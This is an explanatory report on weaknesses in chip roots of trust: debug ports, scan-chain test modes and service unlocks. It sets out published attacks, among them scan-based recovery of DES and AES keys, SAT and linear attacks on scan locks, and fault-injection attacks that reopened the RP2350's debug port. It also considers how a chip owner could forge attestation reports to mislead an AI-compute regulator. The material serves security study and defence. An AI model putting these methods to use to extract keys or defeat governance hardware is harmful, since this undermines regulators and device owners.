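# Debug ports, test modes and manufacturer service unlocks as weaknesses in chip roots of trust

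## Why chips keep test and repair access, and what a root of trust protects

A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret keys and runs its first code. Every later security check on the chip depends on it. The chip also has test and repair access, because factory testers need to check that new chips work, engineers need to see why software crashes, and manufacturers need to find out what broke in returned chips. This work requires seeing the chip's internal state and sometimes controlling it, and anyone trying to steal the keys needs the same access. Manufacturers therefore lock it before a chip goes on sale, but many keep a way to unlock it.

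Who can use test and repair access now matters to governments as well as chip makers. Several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would require AI chips to report truthfully on their own use, or to stop working past some limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware-level mechanisms, including on-chip counters of computation and off-switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. The mechanisms that work inside the chip depend on secrets and settings that someone might be able to reach through a repair port.

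### From power-on to a signed report

Most AI accelerators in use are Nvidia's, and Nvidia publishes little about how its root of trust works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the company's GPU security design from scattered documents and experiments, with informed guesses where direct information was missing. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification gives a much fuller public account of a different, open-source root of trust, which makers can build into data-centre processors, GPUs and drives. This root of trust takes up less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

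When the power comes on, Caliptra's small processor is among the first things on the chip to start. It runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. That code fetches the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), checks the maker's signature on it, computes a hash of it, and only then runs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes, and engineers call computing one "measuring" the code. The firmware then does the same for the next stage, and each later stage repeats the process. Each stage records the next one's hash before running it, so a malicious program cannot erase the record that it started.

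The read-only code checks signatures against data stored in fuses. A fuse is a bit of memory that the factory can set once and nobody can change back; fuses are also called one-time-programmable (OTP) memory. Caliptra's fuses hold a random seed that differs in every chip, a hash of the maker's public keys, a counter that blocks old firmware with known security holes, and a record of the chip's lifecycle stage. The seed matters most. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed, derives the chip's identity key from it and clears the unscrambled copy, so software never handles the seed.

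The seed is a device-unique secret. A secret in the circuit design is global, because every chip made from that design contains it. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to expect such a secret to become worthless within a number of quarters. An attacker can get it by taking one chip apart, and "loss of one part is not going to trigger any alarms".

Attestation, a signed report by the chip about its identity, software and settings, lets somebody far away rely on all this. NVIDIA offers services that check such reports for anything from one GPU to a worldwide fleet. Suppose the checker, the outside party that relies on the report, is a regulator. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it with the recorded fingerprints and a chain of certificates. The maker's signature at the top of the chain shows that the chip is genuine. Each key below it signs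 the next key and the fingerprint of the software that holds that next key, and the regulator compares those fingerprints with a list of good ones. The random number shows that the report is new. One certificate in Caliptra's chain also has a DEBUG flag, which the read-only code sets if debug access is unlocked, so a chip with a sound root of trust will report that its debug port is open.

All of this depends on a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who copies the key can sign any report, on any computer. NVIDIA says the factory fuses a signing key into each Blackwell GPU, where it stays hidden from software, firmware and the host computer. NVIDIA doesn't mention test equipment or debug tools, perhaps only for brevity, but these can bypass software entirely.

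### One chip, from wafer to repair bench

A factory makes many chips on each silicon wafer and tests them there to find the defective ones before anyone pays to package them. A blank Caliptra chip starts out locked, and the tester unlocks it with a secret value called an unlock token. At this point the token is the same for every chip, because the fuses that could hold a different one are still empty. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the stages that follow and what each leaves open. The life-cycle controller in the table is the small block that moves a chip from one stage to the next.

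| Stage | Who needs access, and why | What is open on a Caliptra chip |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry or test contractor, to find defects | Debug ports and factory test functions |
| Between test steps, or in transit | Nobody | Life-cycle controller only |
| Key loading | Factory equipment, to burn fuses and collect a certificate request | Life-cycle controller, and a chip-level port if the designer allows it |
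| Normal service | Nobody, day to day | Life-cycle controller only |
| Field debugging | Engineers, to trace a fault that the logs do not explain | Debug ports, and some factory test functions if the designer allows them |
| Return to the maker | Failure analysts, to find the cause | Debug ports and factory test functions |
| Scrap | Nobody | Life-cycle controller only |

After the wafer test, the chips are shipped, often to another company, to be packaged and tested again. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, from a second open-source root-of-trust project, describes locked test states meant to protect chips in transit. The recipient needs a token to resume testing.

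Key loading is the delicate step. The chip can produce the seed with its own random-number generator, or the factory can load one from outside, in which case something other than the chip has held the secret. The chip then derives its identity key and sends a certificate request, which a secured server signs. OpenTitan does not trust the wafer foundry or the packaging contractor with device secrets. Only the chip and one appliance on the factory floor may hold them, and the security model assumes that the foundry and contractor do not collude to defeat chip authentication. For the security chips in its network switch trays, NVIDIA runs separate certificate authorities for each manufacturing facility, which should keep a leak at one plant from compromising chips made at the others.

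Who signs a chip's identity depends on who is buying the chip. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes three arrangements. A cloud company that makes its own chips loads the keys and signs for them itself. A vendor that builds for one customer loads the seed, and the customer signs when the chip arrives. A vendor that sells on the open market does both the loading and the signing. An AI accelerator on general sale falls under the third arrangement, so a regulator who checks one starts from the vendor's signature and has to trust the vendor's factory.

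The chip now ships with its ports closed. Its owner can still burn a few fuses, for example to retire a compromised key or to mix in fresh random bits in case someone copied the seed earlier. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges in the specification that adding random bits doesn't protect against an attacker who reads the fuses after the owner has set them, such as when the chip is returned for repair.

Chips in service fail often enough that someone has to diagnose them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees for AI, cite Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Engineers can diagnose many such faults from error logs without opening a debug port. For the rest, two open designs disagree on whether debugging in the field is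 worth the risk. Caliptra allows a signed unlock of a chip in service, with up to eight levels of privilege. OpenTitan rejected the idea for its own production chips, reasoning that an outside party could take over an unlocked device without the processor receiving any sign of it.

OpenTitan and Caliptra agree more about returns. RMA, short for return merchandise authorisation, means sending a faulty chip back to its maker, and also the state in which the maker can get full access to the chip. In OpenTitan, the maker holds a different RMA token for each chip, and a chip that enters the state can never go back into production. Caliptra also treats RMA as the end of a chip's working life. The maker uses this access to diagnose the fault rather than repair the chip. Afterwards, the maker of a Caliptra chip can scrap it by burning the fuses that hold its secrets so that they can't be read.

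### Test modes, debug ports and service unlocks

The table groups together features that work quite differently. A test mode is a state in which factory test functions are switched on, chiefly scan, which links the chip's internal registers into a long chain so that a tester can load and read them. Software permissions do not restrict scan, because software is not running in any useful sense during it. A debug port lets an outside tool halt a processor and read or write its memory, commonly over JTAG, the standard serial port for testing and debugging. OpenTitan controls the two separately, and its development chips have debug without scan.

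A service unlock is permission to reopen test or debug access that a chip's maker has locked. To get it, the requester proves knowledge of a secret or signs a challenge from the chip. Abuse of a test mode or debug port usually starts with physical access to a chip and a flaw in its locks, but an attacker can start abusing a service unlock by stealing a file, without having the chip. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (2024), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes leaked or stolen unlock credentials and notes that firms often have to share these credentials because several companies contribute to one product.

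JTAG is present in nearly every product, according to MITRE's *CWE-1191*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security weaknesses. MITRE's 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses includes weak access control on such interfaces. *CWE-1191* gives the example of a home router with a strong login prompt. Someone who uses JTAG to halt the router's processor before the operating system starts can bypass the prompt and copy all the firmware.

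For a root of trust, an open path can yield several things:

- **Stored keys.** NIST describes chips that fail to clear their registers before entering debug mode, which leaves secrets there for the tool to read.
- **Control of running code.** MITRE's *TID-119* covers debug ports through which an intruder can read memory, alter it and steer the processor.
- **Changed settings.** A badly designed debug mode can lift the locks on security settings, and a usage limit or a counter of computation would be one more setting.
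- **False reports.** A stolen attestation key produces these directly. An intruder can also leave the key alone and alter the software after the chip has measured it, and the chip will then sign an accurate fingerprint of code that it is no longer running.

Caliptra's hardware clears the keys and replaces the device seed with a publicly known debug value before the debug port opens, and only a cold start restores the real seed. A chip opened for debugging therefore cannot sign with its original identity. This protection works as long as the clearing always happens first and the rest of the chip, which is outside Caliptra's design, never opens for debugging without signalling Caliptra.

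### When the owner is the adversary

The owner of a chip usually wants its root of trust to work. A bank or a cloud company, for example, wants its keys kept from thieves, and helps protect them by locking its data centre. But when a regulator uses the chip to check on its owner, the owner has a motive to falsify the chip's report. The owner also has the chip in its own building for years, along with thousands of others on which to practise attacks.

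How far that party will go depends on who it is and what it wants. Petrie and Aarne treat an AI company under domestic rules as a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it can avoid detection. Fear of whistleblowers would limit the work to a few trusted employees. A state under a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists and may have helped design the chip. A state that has decided to break the treaty openly might employ thousands. Opening one chip may be enough to steal data, but evading a licence scheme could require modifying thousands or even millions of chips.

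Maintenance access is a particular problem because it can make attacks practical at scale. Ansari reckons that a state laboratory can cut into a chip and edit its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. An unlock token that works on every chip avoids that per-chip cost. Ansari also quotes a finding by RAND, the US research organisation, that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari concludes, as do Petrie and Aarne, that governance hardware need not be unbreakable, provided that breaking it costs more than complying or leaves traces an inspector can find. That standard is sensible for attacks with drills and lasers, but it fits a debug port less well, because the port works as its designers intended and using it may leave no mark on the package.

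Caliptra's specification is unusually explicit about which attacks the design is meant to resist. The attackers it lists range from a layperson to an expert with developer-level knowledge. Their tools include debuggers, electron microscopes, ion beams, and voltage, clock and laser fault injectors, which disturb a running chip to cause a chosen error. A physical attacker has unrestricted use of every connector and port, including JTAG, and may pour liquid nitrogen over the chip's package. But CHIPS Alliance excludes any attack that requires removing the package's lid. It also excludes factory security and physical design countermeasures, which are the responsibility of the company that builds the chip.

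The document is not quite consistent about invasive attacks. Its list of assets includes the threat of an expert reading the fuses invasively, and calls for shielding against it. Elsewhere it assumes that an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time" to induce faults, and says that reading the seed should at least destroy the chip. That is decent protection for a cloud company worried about thieves, because a thief who extracted the key would still have to smuggle a counterfeit into the company's racks to use it. CHIPS Alliance considers an adversary who can do this very powerful. But an owner who wants to deceive a regulator already controls the racks. It can destroy one chip out of 16,000 to extract the key, put a computer with that key in the empty slot, and report the chip lost if an inspector asks about it.

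## Scan chains and factory test modes

If a chip's factory scan circuitry still works, its owner may be able to get its key without destroying the chip. Scan is the standard way to test digital chips because it finds most defects and takes up little silicon. Each register in the scan chain holds one bit, and many of those bits depend on the chip's secrets while it is encrypting or signing.

### How a scan test works

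Testing a chip with every possible input is impractical. Das, in *Differential Scan-Based Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2013), points out that fully checking a single ten-input AND gate takes 1,024 patterns, and a real chip can have several hundred inputs. Scan lets the tester check the gates between the registers directly. Designers put a small switch in front of each register. In normal operation, the register takes its next value from the chip's logic. When the tester turns on a signal called scan enable, each register takes its neighbour's value instead, so all the bits move one place along the chain at every clock tick.

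To run a test, the tester shifts in a pattern, turns scan enable off and runs the chip for one clock cycle, in which every register captures the output of the logic that feeds it. The tester then turns scan enable back on, shifts the results out while shifting the next pattern in, and compares the results with those expected from a working chip.

Take a toy circuit with four registers, A to D, in that order along the chain. One of its gates is an AND gate, which should output 1 when B and C both hold 1. The tester wants to know whether a defect has left that output stuck at 0, and spends four ticks loading the pattern 0110. (XOR, in the table, gives 1 when its two inputs differ.)

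| Register | What it captures | Loaded value | After one tick, sound chip | After one tick, AND gate stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B AND C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | C XOR D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | NOT B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | A OR D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The working chip now holds 1100 and the defective one holds 0100. Four more clock ticks shift the bits out, and the wrong bit comes last because A is furthest from the output. Only patterns that put a 1 in both B and C can expose this defect, so test engineers use software to work out patterns for each possible fault.

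Time on a test machine is expensive, and a chip needs more of it as the number of patterns and the length of the chain grow. With a million registers on one chain and a 50 MHz clock, each pattern takes 20 milliseconds to shift in, so ten thousand patterns take more than three minutes per chip. If the designer splits the registers into a thousand chains of a thousand, each pattern takes 20 microseconds and all ten thousand take a fifth of a second.

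A thousand chains would need a thousand input pins and a thousand output pins, which no maker can spare. Designers therefore add test compression. One circuit spreads the data from a few input pins across all the chains, and another combines the chains' outputs into a few bits, usually by XORing them. The first circuit needs little input data because most bits in a typical test pattern can take any value without affecting the test.

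### From register contents to a key

Ciphers get much of their strength from repetition. DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, scrambles a 64-bit block in sixteen rounds, each mixing in 48 bits drawn from a 56-bit key. Someone who sees only the input and final output has to undo all sixteen rounds. But a tester can stop the chip after the first round and shift out the intermediate result, which leaves only one round to undo.

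*Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2004) described the first published attack of this kind. The attacker first has to find the cipher's registers in the stream of bits, because the order of registers in a chain follows their physical position on the chip, which an outsider doesn't know. Yang and colleagues did this with 64 pairs of inputs, changing one bit at a time and seeing which output bits changed with it. They then needed only three chosen inputs to recover the 48 key bits used in the first round.

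Pearce, Karri and Tan (2022), in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, explain why three readings are enough. In each round, DES XORs the data with the round key and passes the result, six bits at a time, through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which returns four bits. An attacker who can read the registers can work back to those four bits, because the rest of the round is either public or under the attacker's control. Each four-bit output comes from exactly four of the 64 possible inputs, so one reading leaves four candidates for six bits of the key. A second reading, with a different known input, gives another four, and the correct candidate must be in both sets. In their example, the second reading leaves one or two candidates, and if two remain, a third reading identifies the correct one.

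The same three inputs work for all eight S-boxes at once. Kodera, Yanagisawa and Togawa (2013), in *Scan-based Attack against DES and Triple DES Cryptosystems Using Scan Signatures*, count 512 possible values when the key is split by S-box, instead of 2^48. Yang and colleagues recovered the remaining eight key bits by repeating the attack on the second and third rounds, although trying all 256 combinations would also have worked.

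By 2004 anyone with the right hardware could find a DES key by brute force, so the paper mattered mostly for its method. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, has a key of at least 128 bits, far too long to guess. In 2005 Yang, Wu and Karri showed in *Secure Scan* that scan could reveal an AES key too. The circuit they attacked mixes in two round keys during the first clock tick, and the second hides the effect of the first. The attacker runs two inputs that differ in a single bit and XORs the results, which cancels out the second round key because it is the same both times.

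The attacker counts how many register bits differ between the two runs. This number depends on one byte of the first key and on inputs that the attacker already knows. It is between 7 and 25, and four of the possible counts (9, 12, 23 and 24) can each come from only one pair of values inside the cipher. A count of 9, for instance, means that the input byte combined with the key was either 226 or 227, which leaves two candidates for the key byte. After all sixteen bytes, as Das notes, 2^16 (65,536) possible keys remain, which a computer can try almost instantly.

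Yang and colleagues report that the attack needs 544 inputs on average. Their figures for the two stages, 24 and 512, add up to 536, and they seem to count each pair of inputs as one, so the real number could be nearer a thousand. A thousand readings would still take only 20 seconds, even on a chip with a million registers in a single chain, where each reading takes 20 milliseconds.

A bare AES circuit is an easier target than a whole processor, where unrelated activity changes other bits in the scan chain. Yang and colleagues expected statistical analysis to deal with this, but their own figures come from simulation. Their evidence from products in use involves a simpler attack, in which people had already read the secret keys out of several types of satellite TV receiver through the JTAG port without any cryptanalysis.

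Chips sign attestation reports with public-key algorithms such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which work differently from DES and AES. *Test Versus Security* (Da Rolt, Das and colleagues, 2014) surveys scan attacks on these algorithms, which usually process the secret key one bit at a time. The attacker computes what the registers should contain if the next bit is 0 and if it is 1, checks which prediction matches the chip, and moves on to the next bit. Das found that blinding, an existing defence that mixes random numbers into the calculation to counter power measurement, also stops this attack because it makes the register contents unpredictable. Defences against simpler power measurements and against fault injection did not help.

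Da Rolt and colleagues argue that test compression can leave keys open to attacks based on differences, which some researchers overlooked when they hoped compression would protect keys as a side effect. Compression XORs many registers together, so an attacker sees only their combinations and loses information, but a known difference in the input still produces a predictable difference in the output. Das describes an AES attack that works if even one key-dependent register can influence the output. Large designs also commonly have a second test mode that bypasses compression, because engineers need the raw bits to diagnose a fault.

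Da Rolt and colleagues sort attackers into four classes. Even the lowest, the "amateur", controls the input and the scan-enable signal, sees the scan output, and knows the cipher and its timing. That is enough for the basic attack, so very little else protects the key once someone has working scan access.

### The smartcard test fuse

Smartcard makers commonly dealt with this by blowing a polysilicon fuse, a thin conducting strip on the chip, after testing. This disabled access to the test circuits, which makers of ordinary microcontrollers left fully intact. The fuse was a piece of wiring, unlike the fuses in a root of trust, which are bits of memory. Kömmerling and Kuhn's 1999 paper *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* describes the practice and how attackers undid it.

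Attackers bridged the gap with fine metal probes or a focused ion beam, a machine that can remove and deposit material at nanometre scale. They then used the maker's test logic to copy the card's entire memory. A probing workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, though Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble one from second-hand parts for under $10,000. An ion-beam machine cost less than $500,000, and many companies rented time on theirs for a few hundred dollars an hour. Pay-TV piracy was profitable enough to justify these costs.

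Those smartcards had two layers of metal wiring and features of half a micrometre or more. An AI accelerator has many more layers and far finer wiring, so the same repair would take better equipment and much more skill. But blowing a fuse still leaves a complete set of test circuits on the chip, and repairing that one link would make them work again.

Kömmerling and Kuhn advised destroying the test circuitry. A designer could put the test interface for one chip on the area of its neighbour on the wafer, so that sawing the wafer into chips would sever every connection. Essential parts of the test logic could also go in the strip that the saw grinds away, which is 80 to 200 micrometres wide. An attacker with an ion beam can repair a broken wire but can't realistically rebuild a missing circuit. After sawing, the maker can't use scan either, whether to test the packaged chip or to examine one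 that a customer returns.

Some makers have used "fuses" that were even easier to reverse. Flylogic Engineering reported in a 2008 alert on IOActive's website that two of Atmel's secure memory chips relied on a fuse made from an ordinary rewritable memory cell. Ultraviolet light reset the cell, after which anyone could read or change everything in the memory.

### Keeping secrets off the scan chain

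Many makers want to test packaged chips and diagnose returned chips, so they look for ways to keep scan chains in place without exposing keys. Test engineers were debating this problem when the DES attack came out. Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers* quotes the view that full test access is in "complete contradiction to security requirements". One panellist, Erik Jan Marinissen, thought proper control of a chip's life cycle could keep test features switched off while secrets were in use. Karri, who had just helped break DES through scan, was far more pessimistic.

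Leaving the key registers out of the scan chain, the obvious defence, does not stop the attacks on DES and AES described above, because they never read those registers. IBM went further in a cryptographic coprocessor for its mainframes and put every register with secret contents on a special chain that only the manufacturer could reach. This still left the manufacturer a way in, and Yang and colleagues object that in a dedicated encryption chip almost every register holds something related to the key.

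The chip can also clear its registers whenever it switches between normal operation and test mode. This blocks an attacker who runs the cipher normally and then switches to scan. But *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) cites attacks that extracted the key without leaving test mode. In that mode, an attacker can shift chosen data into the cipher's registers and use the one-tick capture step to run a round. The chip therefore also has to keep the real key out of the cipher logic during testing, because clearing intermediate results achieves very little if the key is still feeding that logic.

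Yang and colleagues had proposed a design that does so in the same paper as their AES attack. The chip powers up in an "insecure" mode, in which scan works but the cipher uses a dummy key held in a "mirror key register". A command then moves it to "secure" mode, which loads the real key and switches scan off. Returning to insecure mode requires cutting the power, which erases every intermediate result. Caliptra's hardware similarly swaps the device seed for a public debug value before opening the debug port.

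This protection needs little extra circuitry. It added 412 logic gates, or 1.3%, to an AES circuit of 31,234, and no more than 1.6% in any of the four versions that Yang and colleagues built. Da Rolt and colleagues judge that it seems to work, but note that testers can't check the stored key. The protection depends entirely on the few signals that keep scan off in secure mode, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a fault in one of them could expose the key. They suggest putting several switches in a row so that an attacker would have to cause faults in all of them at once. Their reasoning assumes that attackers can only cause faults at random, which is optimistic if an attacker has a laser and plenty of spare chips.

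Da Rolt and colleagues propose a different check, based on the fact that a real scan test runs the chip's logic for only one or two clock cycles between shifts. Their circuit counts these cycles and, if there are more, blocks the scan output and flushes the registers. This would stop an attacker who lets the chip start up, load its key and begin encrypting. It would not have stopped the attack on Yang and colleagues' bare AES circuit, which needed only one cycle after a reset.

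A chip can also test itself. In built-in self-test, it generates its own test patterns and compresses the results into a short signature, which should match that of a sound chip. If the intermediate results can't be seen from outside, an attacker learns nothing useful. But the signature shows only that a chip is faulty, and failure analysts need to know where the fault is. Da Rolt and colleagues recommend self-test for makers who can do without a detailed diagnosis, and disconnecting the scan chain for those who don't need to test chips in the field. A maker who wants both detailed diagnosis and field testing has to control access to the chain or keep secrets out of it.

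### Scan locks and how researchers broke them

One way to control access is to require a password before scan will work. Da Rolt and colleagues point out that if all chips share one password, a single leak opens every chip, and if each chip has its own, someone has to keep a database of them all. The alternative is to let anyone operate the chain but scramble its output, so that only a tester who knows the scrambling can read it.

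Early scramblers were weak. One proposal placed inverters at secret points along the chain to flip some of the bits. This does not stop an attack based on differences, because if two bits differ, their inverted versions differ too. Shuffling the order of the registers hides more, but it can still leak whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which some attacks can use.

Stronger locks came from work on a separate problem, the theft of chip designs. In logic locking, a designer adds gates controlled by a secret key, without which the chip gives wrong outputs, so a foundry that copies only the layout has a design that doesn't work. Researchers defeated many such schemes with a SAT solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on a working chip bought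 on the market, discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's, and repeats this until only correct keys are left.

This attack depends heavily on scan, which lets the attacker set and read the registers inside the circuit. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018) shows how much scan helps even without a solver. Scan divides the circuit into small pieces, one in front of each register. If a piece contains only two of the secret gates, the attacker has four combinations to try. Designers therefore began to lock the scan chain as well, and the same lock would hinder an attacker trying to reach any cryptographic keys on the chip.

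*Encrypt Flip-Flop* also proposes a lock with a fixed key, which *ScanSAT* (2019) used as a test case. The attack treats the scrambling along the chain as more locked logic, so the unknown scrambling key becomes one more set of values for the solver to find. *ScanSAT* reports recovering the key every time, after only a few rounds of elimination, from locks with a fixed key and from some whose key changed.

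The most demanding version changes the key at every clock tick, even while a pattern is still moving through the chain. *DynUnlock* (2020) breaks this version too. A pseudo-random number generator inside the chip produces the keys, and its starting value determines the whole sequence, so the attacker needs to find only that value.

*GF-Flush* (2021) recovers the key much faster than the solver-based attacks by ignoring the rest of the chip. If every register starts at 0, the bits that come out of the chain depend only on the lock. The generator in these locks is a linear feedback shift register, a simple circuit that makes each new bit by XORing earlier ones. The lock also scrambles the data with XOR, so each output bit gives one linear equation in the unknown key bits, and computers solve large sets of linear equations easily. *GF-Flush* recovers keys of up to 500 bits in under seven seconds,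 about a hundredth of the time the solver-based attacks take. A generator built like a proper cipher would resist this attack, but it would take up more of the chip.

Even blocking the scan output entirely can leave a key exposed. *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (2019) attacks a design that does this. The registers holding the design's key are outside the scan chain in one mode and part of it in another, and they keep their contents when the mode changes. The attacker boots the chip to load the key, switches modes, and shifts a key bit along the chain to a register that affects one of the chip's ordinary output pins. As with the attacks that never leave test mode, the designer had blocked one output but left the secret in the chip, where it could still be moved.

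These attacks need a working chip and usually a detailed copy of its circuit. That would stop most thieves, but it is less of an obstacle for a state that can reverse-engineer a chip or has people who worked on the design.

Recent design work often assumes that the scan chain is closed. *ARIANNA* (2025) describes a tool for hiding part of a chip's design inside a small block of reprogrammable logic. The known attacks on such blocks use scan, and *ARIANNA* rules them out by assuming that designers will either adopt a secure scan scheme or blow fuses after testing. If they choose fuses, the protection depends on how hard it is to reconnect a blown fuse. Smartcard pirates had managed this by 1999, on much simpler chips.

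## Debug ports, fuse locks and faults that reopen them

Unlike the wire in a smartcard's test fuse, the fuse that closes a modern chip's debug port has no effect until other circuits read it at power-on, store a copy and act on that copy. An attacker can therefore reopen the port without repairing the fuse, either by making the chip misread it or by changing the copy afterwards, usually through fault injection.

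### From the pins to memory

Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2025) describes how an engineer can read one word of memory on a crashed chip that uses an Arm processor design. The debugger connects to a few pins, using JTAG or a two-wire alternative called serial wire debug. The debug port receives bits one at a time, collects them in a shift register until it has a complete request, and then passes the request over an internal bus to an access port.

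An access port is a block of circuitry that can read and write addresses on the chip, much as a processor does. The debugger controls it through three registers, which hold the type of access (including its size and whether it is secure), the address, and the data. When the debugger reads the data register, the access port fetches the word from memory, and the word goes back to the debugger through the pins.

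One debug port can serve several access ports. On Arm's larger processors, one access port usually leads to the debug registers, which a debugger uses to halt and inspect a processor core, and another can lead straight to main memory. The direct route bypasses the processor's caches and its memory management unit, the circuit that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Engineers want this because it shows them what main memory contains, but it also means that an operating system's permissions do not apply to the debugger. On the small Cortex-M processors found in microcontrollers, a single access port reaches the debug registers and everything else the processor can address.

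Arm chips rely on permission signals, wires that other hardware holds on or off, to block unauthorized debugging. Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a Secure world, for keys and trusted code, and a Non-secure world for everything else. Invasive debugging can halt a processor and change its state, while non-invasive debugging only observes, for example by recording which instructions run. Microchip's *Debug*, a page from a chip manual, lists four signals, one for each combination of world and type of debugging.

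| | Observe only | Halt and change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal world | NIDEN | DBGEN |
| Secure world | SPNIDEN | SPIDEN |

A debug request can fail at two points. If debugging is off altogether, the access port does not forward the request to memory. If only Secure debugging is off, the access port labels its requests Non-secure, and Secure memory and peripherals reject them. With this setting, a manufacturer can let customers debug their own programs without exposing the keys. Both protections depend on the state of a few wires, so an attacker will look for whatever controls those wires.

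### Open until software closes it

On some chips, ordinary software locks the debug port. MITRE's *CWE-1244*, an entry on debug access that is too permissive for the secrets it exposes, gives the example of a chip with a one-bit register that disables JTAG when set to 1. The chip runs its read-only boot code first, then hands over to the product's own software, which sets the bit. JTAG is open until then, so someone with a debugger attached from reset can change what the boot code does and read out everything on the chip, including its encryption keys. A test after startup will miss this weakness because the port is closed by then.

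MITRE cites an F-Secure Labs report headed "JTAG access is not permanently disabled" on ClickShare, Barco's wireless presentation system for meeting rooms.

The fix is to have the bit start at 1, so that the port stays closed until something opens it. The designer has to do this before the chip goes into production. Software can't close the gap later, because the gap exists only while that software isn't running.

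A debug port that starts closed still needs a sound check on who may open it. MITRE's other example comes from a processor design used in a hardware-security contest, with bugs for contestants to find. A debugger was supposed to need both sufficient privilege and the right password, but the circuit combined the two checks with OR instead of AND. A requester with sufficient privilege could therefore get in without passing the password check.

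### Eight copies of one bit

The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, has much stronger protection. A single chip costs $1.10, but the CCC talk *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. Raspberry Pi also invited the public to break those defences, so their performance is unusually well documented.

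A company that builds the RP2350 into a product can burn a debug-disable flag into the chip's fuses. Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* that the chip stores eight copies of the flag and treats it as set if at least three of them are set. Hardware reads the copies before any software runs, which closes the reset window for the port. Nobody can unburn a fuse, so an attacker has to make the chip misread at least six of the eight copies.

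Suppose a disturbance makes the chip misread each copy with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. A flag with one copy would fail once in ten attempts, and the flag with eight copies about once in 43,000. A machine that tried once a second would still succeed in about twelve hours on average. The threshold also means that fewer errors are needed to lock the port (three false 1s) than to open it (six false 0s).

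This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and it covers only the reading of the fuses. A register can then override the result. Embassy's *Struct Debugen*, the documentation for an open-source software library, states that setting bits in this register fully overrides the debug-disable flag. The same bits override the chip's debug keys, which are secret values that a product's maker can enrol to restrict the port to people who supply the right one. Only trusted software in the Secure world can write to the register, but the register doesn't have the fuses' redundancy, and both the flag and the keys depend on it.

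### What the public contest found

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret out of a locked chip's fuse memory. Nobody succeeded within the month allowed, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries and a further attack by Hextree, a team the company had commissioned to test the chip. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by people behind all five attacks, describes them in more detail.

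Aedan Cullen's entry reopened the debug port. When the RP2350 powers on, a small circuit reads the security settings from the fuses. An attacker might try to corrupt the settings by cutting power to the fuse memory during this read, so the circuit also reads a known value, called a guard word, close to each important setting. A wrong guard word indicates tampering. But when the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value it read correctly. Cullen cut the power just after the circuit had read the guard word. Every later read returned that same word, so the checks passed and the chip used the guard word as its settings.

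The guard word happens to have a 0 where the debug-disable flag should be and a 1 in the position that turns off the Arm cores, which run secure boot. The chip therefore started with debugging open and on its spare RISC-V cores, which use a different instruction set and are supposed to stay disabled on a locked chip. Reading the secret was then straightforward. The eight copies didn't help because the chip read them all through the same circuit, so a single fault made every reading wrong.

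The other attacks didn't need the debug port. The table shows what each one did, what protection Raspberry Pi could offer for chips already sold, and whether the company fixed the problem in the A4, a revised chip it released in July 2025.

| Attacker | Method | Result | Protection for chips already sold | Fixed in the A4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Power cut while the chip reads its fuses | Debug port reopens | None | Yes |
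| Marius Muench | Voltage dip that makes the processor skip an instruction in the reboot code | Unsigned code runs | Burn a fuse to disable one type of reboot | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse during the signature check | Unsigned code runs | None | Yes |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses while boot code locks the fuse memory | Protected fuse contents become readable | Burn fuses to disable loading over USB | Yes |
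| IOActive | Imaging the fuses with an ion beam | Partial copy of the fuse contents | Store secrets in a disguised form | No |

The RP2350 has four glitch detectors, circuits that detect sudden disturbances and reset the chip. At their highest sensitivity they caught many voltage glitches, but they missed enough for attacks to remain feasible. Muench and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' calibration and placement. The detectors are calibrated for the chip's normal clock speed of 150 MHz, but the code that handles USB loading runs on a slower clock. They also sit at particular places on the chip, so they may miss an electromagnetic pulse that affects a small area elsewhere.

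The chip can also add random delays to its security checks so that an attacker can't predict when to inject a fault. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) now advises customers not to use this feature, because in practice the delays can make an attack easier to time. The contest also led the company to lower its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row and how much a laser attack costs.

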